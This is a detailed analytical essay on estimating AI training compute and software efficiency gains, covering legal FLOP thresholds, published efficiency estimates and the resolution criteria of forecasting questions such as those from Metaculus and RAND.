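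OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 19 of the 33, and none of those 19 has a high-precision figure. The eight with no figure include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI counted them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips to exceed 10^25 FLOP. It named another 22 models that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. Figures are often missing for less compute-intensive models too. Of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, 44 had a known training compute, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

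These gaps matter for forecasts because compute data is often worst for frontier models, which determine whether a compute milestone has been reached.

### The largest training run

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Its successor, Grok 4, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

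GPT-6 Astra has probably overtaken both. *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (Internazionale, 2026) puts its training compute at nearly 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times GPT-1's 1.8 × 10^19, which implies at least 9 × 10^26. The article describes its figures as estimates, since the large AI companies don't give details of their training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the same numbers to a New York Times feature from October, so both sources are probably repeating one estimate. That estimate falls inside the 16-bit range calculated above.

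The other two methods are little help with Astra. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has not disclosed the model's parameter count, so outsiders cannot count its training operations. Benchmark scores would be a poor guide even without the problem of reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. With scores this close to 100%, a difference of a fraction of a point could change the compute estimate severalfold.

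Astra may not be the largest either. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic's Mythos 5 "probably" used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and that GPT-5.5 possibly did too. This figure is one writer's guess and is less than 1.5 times the estimate for Astra, so errors in either number could easily reverse the order.

The estimate for Astra also looks low against the trend. Grok 4 came out 14 months earlier, in July 2025. If the largest training run had grown fivefold a year since then, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly three times the Astra figure. Growth may have slowed, xAI may have been ahead of the trend in 2025, or someone may have trained a larger model without revealing its scale. The Astra estimate may also be too low by a factor of three, which would be within the normal range of error even for a Confident estimate.

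Company disclosures have not settled the matter, because they tend to be in other units:

- SpaceX, which owns xAI, stated in its filing for a stock market listing that the next Grok should have "multiple trillions of parameters", according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Without the number of active parameters and training tokens, this can't produce a FLOP figure.
- OpenAI disclosed its computing capacity in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, with an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.
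- Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

A company's power supply and spending give an upper bound on the compute it could have used to train a model, but the bound is loose because much of an AI company's compute goes to serving customers and running experiments. Anthropic's spending in that quarter, for example, would pay for 10 to 20 training runs at Infobae's estimate of Astra's cost.

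### What counts as training

Even two people with a developer's complete records could report different totals, because they might disagree about which operations to include.

Outsiders would first need a rule for counting operations in different number formats. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can record about twice as many FLOP on the same chips in the same time. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, as Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains, so the extra operations may not improve the model proportionally. Some developers also report a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation. Epoch AI counts these as two, and anyone who doesn't make this conversion gets half the correct total.

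Compute estimates increasingly depend on how they treat reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Epoch AI's main figure covers pre-training, and its database has a separate column for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. If a developer moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, a count that omits the later stage will show a decline. OpenAI made this kind of shift with GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI believes that total training compute fell as well. The formula for counting operations also omits the compute used to generate the model's attempts, which is about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, and the developer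 may discard many of those attempts.

An estimate based on a model's own parameters and training tokens also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. Generating 5 trillion tokens with a model that has 300 billion active parameters takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the output, getting 5 trillion usable tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as the entire training of some models on Epoch AI's list.

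If a larger teacher model wrote the data, the compute used to train the teacher might also count toward the model's total. Including it can change the total 34-fold, as the DistilBERT example showed. Outsiders rarely know whether there was a teacher, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Failed runs and preliminary experiments can also use a great deal of compute. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, described companies "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. The two direct methods can also give different totals when part of a run fails. If a cluster runs for 100 days and spends 20 of them repeating work lost to a fault, counting chips and hours gives a total 25% higher than counting the operations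 that produced the final model.

Developers often build several models on one base. Brockman called GPT-5.5 "a new base" and "a new pre-train", according to *GPT-6*, a page on the site LifeArchitect. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the total for each model built on it. This works for judging a single model, but adding the totals together counts the base more than once. If a base takes 10^27 FLOP and two successors each add 10^26 of separate training, the three totals sum to 3.2 × 10^27, although the developer used only 1.2 × 10^27. When Epoch AI counts how many models exceed a threshold, it avoids this problem by treating models that share a base, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one.

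### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers have chosen differently among these conventions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Neither law adjusts for number format.

The European total covers work intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. It also includes the teacher's compute in distillation. California's total consists of the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but its definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teachers. The table applies these rules to an invented model and leaves out anything a convention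 doesn't mention.

| Work | FLOP | Epoch AI's main figure | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 | Included | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | Separate column | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data with a teacher | 2 × 10^25 | No stated rule | Not mentioned | Included |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 | No stated rule | Not mentioned | Included |
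| Total | | 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

This model is below 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's main figure but above it under California's rule. A forecasting question about that threshold would need to specify which count to use.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed by the legislature in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million, even if its own training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

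Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer keeps working on a model after its large pre-training run, the later versions also count as the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Under the guidelines, developers can calculate their totals from either hardware or operations, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Outsiders can't estimate the compute of most closed models nearly that accurately. Even a Confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a 90% interval from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, so the model could be above or below the European threshold.

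## Measuring software efficiency and the limits of a single number

Effective compute has two factors, training compute and software efficiency. Even if researchers knew every model's exact training compute, they would still have to infer the gain in software efficiency by comparing models from different years.

### Two ways to estimate the gain

The simpler method, which Epoch AI's essay on software progress calls "lines on a graph", starts from a fixed level of capability. The researcher finds the least training compute that any model had needed to reach that level by each date, and measures how fast this minimum falls. If it drops from F₁ to F₂:

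yearly gain = (F₁ / F₂)^(1/years)

If the minimum compute needed to reach a benchmark score fell from 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to 10^24 FLOP in 2025, it fell by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

Few models match closely in capability, so each line usually runs through only a handful of points. The method also breaks down when two models came out close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving in one month annualizes to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. If the releases had been two years apart, the same saving would have been 2.2-fold per year. The comparison probably reflects a difference between OpenAI and xAI more than a month of progress. A threefold error in the compute figures changes the annual rate 1.7-fold when the releases are two years apart, but about 530,000-fold when they are one month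 apart.

The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. A simple version is:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. Suppose b rises by Δb in a year while k stays the same. A new model matches an old one when k × ln(F_new) + b + Δb = k × ln(F_old) + b, which rearranges to:

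yearly gain = F_old / F_new = exp(Δb / k)

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first needed a measure of capability that would outlast individual benchmarks. They gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. A model should score 50% when the two are equal. They then chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This puts two models on one scale even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Project compared with revenue, is a rescaled version of this measure.

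To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in software. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families each supplied four. For LLaMA, k was 0.18, and with that value b rose by 0.30 a year among the most capable models of all developers:

exp(0.30 / 0.18) = exp(1.67) ≈ 5.3

Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the yearly rise in b runs from 0.12 to 0.48, which gives gains of 1.9 to 14. They round these gains to one digit, as in the table.

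| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

The result is very sensitive to k, which enters the calculation twice. When k is lower, compute accounts for less of the improvement, so b has to rise faster, and the formula then divides that faster rise by a smaller number. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Averaging k across the families gives their central estimate of about 6 times a year. Following the models with the best software at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, raises the estimate to about 9.

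### The published estimates

The table gives the main estimates for language models in Epoch AI's essay. The oldest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the prediction errors of language models from 2012 to 2023. The 60-fold figure mentioned earlier comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate and is a weighted average across capability levels. The median across those levels is 16-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated a software figure, though they didn't need one for their time-horizon forecast.

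| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Statistical model and lines on a graph | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Scher (2025), median | Lines on a graph | 16 | None given |
| Scher (2025), overall guess | Judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across families) |
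| Ho and colleagues (2025), alternative | Ordinary regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), check | Direct comparison of models | 10 | 2 to 400 (full range) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Epoch AI's reviewer | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Central estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency run from 3-fold to 20-fold, and widely read documents tend to use the lower ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a conservative estimate of 10-fold yearly growth in effective compute. It attributes a factor of 1.5 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to higher spending, which leaves about 2.7 for software. It also cites a software estimate of 6 for modern models, which would raise the growth in effective compute to 22.5-fold a year.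 Over four years, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold at the lower rate and about 256,000-fold at the higher one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated how much this disagreement matters for one forecast. He modeled whether AI progress could keep accelerating through software alone, with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. When he drew every input at random from its plausible range, progress kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. It did so in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

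### Laboratories with different software

*Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good software in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that software quality differs between laboratories and partly determines how much compute they choose to use.

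Suppose one laboratory has excellent software and builds a leading model with 10^24 FLOP, while a rival with worse software needs 10^25 to match it. A statistician who can't see the difference in software will find that ten times the compute made no difference to performance. The fitted k will be too low, and the estimated software gain too high. If the laboratories with the best software also use the most compute, k will be too high and the estimated software gain too low, because the statistician will attribute some of the software's effect to compute.

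Whitfill tested this with simulated data in which the true yearly gain was 45%. The standard method gave 16.5% when better software was correlated with more training data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when it was correlated with less (−0.5). He doesn't claim to know which case is closer to reality, but he notes as a clue that controlled experiments put the return to additional data at about 0.37, while the 2024 paper's fit put it at about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the paper overstated the rate of progress about ninefold.

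This ninefold correction applies to the logarithm of the gain, so a threefold yearly gain would shrink to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13, a gain of 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways. The 2024 paper had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its data. Epoch AI's reviewer, who co-wrote that paper, calls the objection potentially devastating.

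Ho and colleagues later estimated k by comparing models that one developer trained with the same recipe, so differences between laboratories couldn't distort it. But their main estimate depends on twelve models from Meta, whose returns to compute may not match OpenAI's or Google's.

### When the gain depends on scale

A gain of ten times a year looks suspicious when applied to actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI's reviewer doubts that the algorithms changed enough to account for this. One possible explanation is that new methods raise k as well as b.

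In that case the formula for the gain changes. Suppose the old method has the values k₁ and b₁, the new one has k₂ and b₂, and a developer trains a model on F FLOP with the new method. The old method would need F′ to match it:

k₁ × ln(F′) + b₁ = k₂ × ln(F) + b₂

gain = F′ / F = F^(k₂/k₁ − 1) × exp((b₂ − b₁) / k₁)

When k₁ and k₂ are equal, the first factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When they differ, the gain depends on F. If k₂ is 10% larger than k₁, the first factor is F^0.1, so a gain of 10 at 10^21 FLOP becomes 25 at 10^25 FLOP, even if nobody invents anything new.

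The measured gain then also depends on the direction of the comparison, a problem that *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* raises. In the same example, the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to match the new one at 10^21, a gain of 10. But the new method needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to match the old one at 10^21, a gain of about 8.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. They trained small models of both designs on the same web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and recorded how the prediction error fell as compute increased. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model could remove, and fitted a curve to the remaining error for each design. If we define capability as minus the logarithm of the remaining error, these curves have the form of the equation above, with a k of 0.067 for the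 LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The exponent k₂/k₁ − 1 is therefore 0.39, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

The first version of the paper reported a 6.3-fold advantage at about 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at about 3 × 10^16. A revision changed these figures to the 7.9 and 29 given earlier. Extrapolating the revised curves far beyond the experiments implies an advantage of roughly 500-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 8,000-fold at 10^23.

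The researchers also estimated the total gain from all the innovations they considered. Besides the Transformer, the most important was "Chinchilla" scaling, named after a 2022 model. It corrected earlier advice that, as compute grew, put too much of it into model size and too little into data. The gain from this correction also increases with scale. The first version put the total gain over LSTMs at more than 20,000-fold at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The revised version gives 3,360-fold for 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, down from 6,930-fold for the same year in the first version. Measured in OOMs, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the revised total, and the other innovations together contribute a factor of less than three.

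These totals are uncertain because they require extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, to 10^23 FLOP. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and those on LSTMs less than 10^17. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. From 2012 to 2023, that is a yearly rate of 1.8 to 2.6 times, with a central figure of 2.1. The yearly rate is therefore much less sensitive to the extrapolation than the total.

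Better tuning might also improve the LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs, so part of the measured gap may come from the difference in effort.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates how much efficiency would have risen without growth in compute. According to the first version's curves, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, or by a factor of 3.5 a year. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, or by a factor of 1.9 a year, and most of that gain comes from the Transformer.

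Forethought also suspects that the paper understates how much efficiency gains depend on scale. The paper counts mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but one later study estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another estimated a twentyfold gain at 10^20. Within each study, the advantage grew with compute.

Scale dependence affects forecast dates because the formula for the wait adds compute growth and software growth as if they were independent. In the earlier example, each grew by 0.5 OOMs a year, so a gap of 4.7 OOMs closed in 4.7 years. Suppose compute growth halves to 0.25 OOMs a year. If software growth stays the same, combined growth is 0.75 OOMs a year and the wait is 6.3 years. But if 0.2 of the software growth came from running existing methods at larger scales, that part halves too, so combined growth falls to 0.65 and the wait is 7.2 years.

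### Dependence on the benchmark

Better training data is another possible explanation for the million-fold puzzle, and it makes the gain depend on what the benchmark tests. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with the older Llama 2, trained mostly on random web pages. Qwen3 does far better on the usual benchmarks, but Millidge expects Llama 2 would do better on a test of obscure forum posts from 2008. Hardly anyone wants that ability, but a researcher who measured efficiency with that test could conclude that software had got worse.

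*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separates the effect of better data from that of better model recipes. The experimenters took one published recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

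One of their results shows how much the choice of test can matter. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse than models trained on an older and simpler collection of web pages. The benchmarks were mainly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and much of the Pile's variety probably didn't help with those. The experimenters expect tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers.

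Even on one benchmark, the measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the required score. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reports that in image recognition, the time for required compute to halve can differ by a factor of ten depending on the performance level chosen. A statistical model can average over these levels, but it needs more data and assumes a particular relationship between compute and performance.

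A forecaster can answer this objection by specifying the test in advance and choosing one close to the capability being forecast. If the forecast concerns AI research, it makes sense to ignore forum posts from 2008. But most of the available benchmarks are easier to score than research, and developers train for them. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise somewhat beyond the benchmarks.

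Another assumption is that tests of different abilities all measure one underlying capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Still, the single number predicted scores fairly well on most benchmarks with plenty of data.

Tadepalli sees a deeper problem with using a single number for research ability. In the usual models, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. In his model,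 no improvement in one can make up for slow progress in the other.

### Gains that do not multiply

Forecasters usually compound yearly gains, so a threefold gain each year becomes a 243-fold gain over five years. This assumes that the improvements combine and that each one stays useful.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the first assumption by reverting four improvements to the original Transformer. Measurements of each improvement alone implied that the four together would reduce the compute needed 3.4-fold, but reverting all four at once increased it only 1.3-fold. They compare this with putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the Model T did because the parts don't fit. Testing each part alone therefore exaggerates its value. The data experiment has a similar discrepancy. Multiplying the 12-fold gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from recipes gives a 44-fold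 gain, but the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

Some improvements also stop helping as models grow, and strict filtering of web text is probably one of them. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a small model has little capacity and benefits from seeing only the best text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, lower-quality collection. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank with compute until no filtering worked best. In that case, a filtering gain measured on small models in 2022 shouldn't count towards the effective compute of a frontier model in 2027.

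On the other hand, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling give larger efficiency gains at larger scales, and developers still use them years later. Multiplying yearly gains therefore overstates progress when many of the gains are temporary, and understates it when the lasting ones grow with scale. Comparing a period's first and last methods directly at the same large scale can show which error applies, but it is expensive.

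### Distillation and post-training

Distillation can produce large apparent savings in compute, as DistilBERT showed. But it fits the definition of effective compute badly, because a software gain should also let a developer reach a higher capability with the same compute, and distillation, as Epoch AI's essay points out, provides only the saving. If no model has yet used more than 10^25 FLOP, distilling the best one into a smaller model doesn't show anyone how to get more capability from 10^25 FLOP.

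For this reason, Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimate only from about 6× to about 5× a year, so distillation doesn't seem to drive their result. However, some models in the main analysis may be partly distilled without outsiders knowing.

Whether to include distillation depends on the forecast. Someone predicting when a small company could copy today's best model should include it, since the company will be able to use distillation. It is much less relevant to predicting when the best model will reach a new capability.

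Gains from post-training are harder to estimate because there is little public data on them. Epoch AI's reviewer found only one estimate of the yearly gain, a threefold figure that Anthropic describes as informal and doesn't explain. Other estimates are for single improvements rather than yearly rates. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from individual techniques at 5-fold to 30-fold in 2023, and Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models gave about a 10-fold saving on some benchmarks.

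Missing post-training data can distort estimates of software progress in either direction. A study that measures only prediction error after pre-training can underestimate progress because it misses later improvements. Using benchmark scores but counting only pre-training compute can overestimate it, because some of the gains attributed to software came from extra training. Reasoning models also offset some of the apparent saving in training compute by using more compute each time someone runs them.

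### The case for "several times a year"

Despite all this, Epoch AI's reviewer argues that software efficiency probably improves severalfold a year. Estimates from lines on a graph and from statistical models rest on different assumptions, but both give high rates. OpenAI's early work on image recognition also found fast progress. One comparison needs no complicated statistics. The open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad knowledge test. Comparing it with other GPT models suggests that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

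The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they share some authors and draw on many of the same models, benchmarks and compute estimates. If Epoch AI's database overstated the compute of older models, for instance, several of the efficiency estimates would be too high.

The controlled experiments also give lower rates. Gundlach and colleagues' revised total implies about 2.1 times a year, and the data experiment found 1.57. These results don't rule out faster progress at the frontier, because the experiments left out post-training and synthetic data, which developers now use heavily, and could measure gains that grow with scale only in small models. "Several times a year" is therefore a reasonable description of how quickly the compute needed to match an existing benchmark score falls, but a less reliable guide to how fast the frontier would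 advance if training runs stopped growing.

### Effective compute as capability in other units

Forecasters use effective compute to predict capability, but researchers calculate the software gain from capability in the first place. In the equation, b is the part of a model's capability that its training compute doesn't explain. If b₀ is the software quality of the reference method, then:

effective compute = F × exp((b − b₀) / k)

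ln(effective compute) = ln(F) + (b − b₀) / k = (capability − b₀) / k

Training compute has disappeared from the last expression. For any model with a capability score, effective compute is that score in other units.

GPT-5's score is 1.05 higher than GPT-4's, so its effective compute is exp(1.05 / k) times as large. The increase is about 520-fold with the average k of 0.168, about 190-fold with LLaMA 2's k, and about 6,300-fold with LLaMA 3.1's. None of these estimates depends on how much compute OpenAI used for either model. If OpenAI published those figures, they would change only how the increase is divided between compute and software.

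Plotting these models' capability against their effective compute would therefore be as circular as using training compute estimated from benchmark scores. The invented forecast of a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute becomes a forecast that capability will rise by 0.168 × ln(10,000), or 1.55 points, about one and a half times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This capability milestone is vague, because the predicted rise is 1.1 points with the lowest k and 1.8 with the highest.

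Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring the software gain on something other than the capability they want to predict. Gundlach and colleagues used prediction error on ordinary text. If effective compute is defined this way, the claim that it predicts when AI can do research is empirical and could turn out to be false.

Alternatively, forecasters can fix k and the yearly rise in b in advance and predict the scores of models that don't exist yet. With Ho and colleagues' averages, a model trained two years after GPT-4 on ten times its compute should gain 0.39 points from the extra compute and 0.59 from better software, bringing its score to about 2.6. A score of 2.2 would count against the forecast if someone knew the model's training compute. If the developer kept it secret, the forecaster could keep the equation by concluding that the developer had used hardly more compute than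 GPT-4 took.

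## Writing and resolving questions about compute

When a forecast fails, the forecaster can blame an unpublished compute figure. Forecasting platforms try to prevent such disputes by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the outcome, before anyone forecasts.

Question writers sometimes imagine showing a draft to a clairvoyant who can see the whole future. If she would have to ask what they meant, the draft needs more work. Given the question "Will anyone train a model on 10^27 FLOP by 2027?", she would have to ask whether reinforcement learning and failed runs count, whether "by 2027" includes 2027 itself, and whether the date that matters is the end of training or the model's release. She would also have to ask how to count operations in different number formats. *Long list of AI questions* addresses this by defining a FLOP as one operation on two decimal numbers, "whatever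 their size".

Even a threshold can be unclear. Metaculus has a group of questions about the training compute of any AI model that escapes its developer's control. The threshold for 2026 is written as "10e26". In standard notation, 10e26 means 10^27, but the writer may have meant 10^26.

Once the meaning is fixed, the clairvoyant can answer the question, but a human judge still can't without access to the developers' records. The criteria therefore also have to specify a source and how to resolve the question if sources disagree or nobody publishes a figure.

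### The question about 10^26 FLOP

The Metaculus question that stood at 90% was whether the US government would "deem" that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. For a yes resolution, a developer had to pass the threshold, and the government had to find out and make its finding known. The government could find out because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

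President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question the same day. The revocation was very probably the reason, since it ended the reporting that a government finding would have relied on. In Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), forecasters had given an 89% chance that a president would revoke or substantially amend the order before November 2028.

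This question is a poor example of compute being impossible to measure. Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate a month after the annulment, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put two public models above the threshold by April. If the question had been about outside estimates, it would have resolved Yes and a 90% forecast would have scored well, but the same forecast would have scored very badly if the absence of a government finding had counted as a No, so the choice of source affected the score more than anything the forecasters knew about AI.

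### The question about 10^27 FLOP

The RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote much fuller criteria for its question on 10^27 FLOP, which has separate answers for US and non-US developers. Its *Forecasted Questions* lists a December 2025 consensus of 81% for a US developer and 55% for a non-US one.

A developer's direct statement of its training compute takes precedence, followed by Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates altogether, the organisers will consult experts or other research groups. The model must be published on or before 31 May 2027, so a model that a company trains but doesn't publish won't count, even though the question's title mentions only training.

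GPT-6 Astra is a good test of these rules because its training compute could fall on either side of the threshold. OpenAI disclosed roughly how many chips it used but not the training compute, which could be anywhere from about 6 × 10^26 to 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The rules exclude the press estimate of nearly 10^27 for Astra and the LessWrong guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5, because neither comes from a developer or from Epoch AI. Unless OpenAI publishes a figure, the outcome for Astra depends on Epoch AI's estimate.

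The organisers also ignore Epoch AI's confidence labels, so a Speculative estimate counts as much as a Confident one. Suppose Epoch AI put Astra at 9 × 10^26 FLOP and labelled the estimate Likely, which means a 90% interval of a factor of ten either way. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 47% chance that the true figure is at least 10^27, but Astra wouldn't qualify. If Epoch AI then revised the estimate to 1.1 × 10^27, the question would resolve Yes, even though the chance would have risen only to about 53%.

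The organisers also have no stated rule for a model that Epoch AI lists but never gives a compute estimate. If a developer releases a model without a compute figure, they wait for Epoch AI's estimate, and they turn to experts only if Epoch AI has stopped making estimates. A missing estimate could well happen, since Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models had eight entries without one.

The two main sources may also measure different things, because a developer could include reinforcement learning in its total, while Epoch AI's main figure leaves it out. A model might then pass only if its developer announced the total.

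The criteria handle late evidence better. Once a model qualifies, the question resolves as of the model's publication date, and forecasts made after that date don't count, so nobody can earn points by waiting for rumours about a model that is already out. The organisers will also void the question if they learn that a model published before the question opened in September 2025 had already used 10^27 FLOP. That is fair, because the event would already have happened when forecasting began. But a late disclosure about an old model could then void well over a year of forecasts.

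### Questions about the largest run

A question about the largest training run is harder to resolve than one about a threshold. Evidence about one model is enough to show that someone has passed 10^27 FLOP, but a judge can't show that a run was the largest without knowing that nobody ran a larger one in secret.

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) is a group of questions with the same wording and different dates. A petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The group closed to new forecasts in March 2025, and its final resolution is due at the end of 2030. By January 2025 Metaculus had resolved two of the questions, at 31,700 petaFLOPS-days (about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP) and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days (about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP). Read literally, "ever used" includes secret runs,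 but a judge can compare only known runs, so the resolved values probably underestimate the true maximum.

One outcome may also have changed. An older copy of the Metaculus page shows a result of 13,500 next to a forecast with the same quartiles as the one that later resolved at 31,700. The reason for the difference is unclear and could be a display fault. If the result was revised, it rose 2.3-fold, which is within the usual error of even a Confident estimate. Both results fall in the middle half of the forecast (about 7,700 to 37,300), so the forecasters look reasonable either way, but the same revision would have reversed the answer to a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 20,000.

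The word "estimated" in a later Metaculus question group, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), avoids much of this trouble, because a published estimate can be checked even when the run itself can't. But forecasters have to predict what estimators will publish, and the last question in the group isn't due to resolve until April 2124.

The measured cost of a training run depends on conventions, such as the price assigned to a chip-hour. One year of Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* resolved at $178 million. The median forecast was $128 million and the middle half ran from $60 million to $214 million, so the forecast was decent for whatever measure the judge used. But a run that costs $178 million at $2 per chip-hour costs $267 million at $3, which is outside the middle half. A company that owns its chips pays neither price, so someone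 has to decide how to spread the purchase price over the chips' working life.

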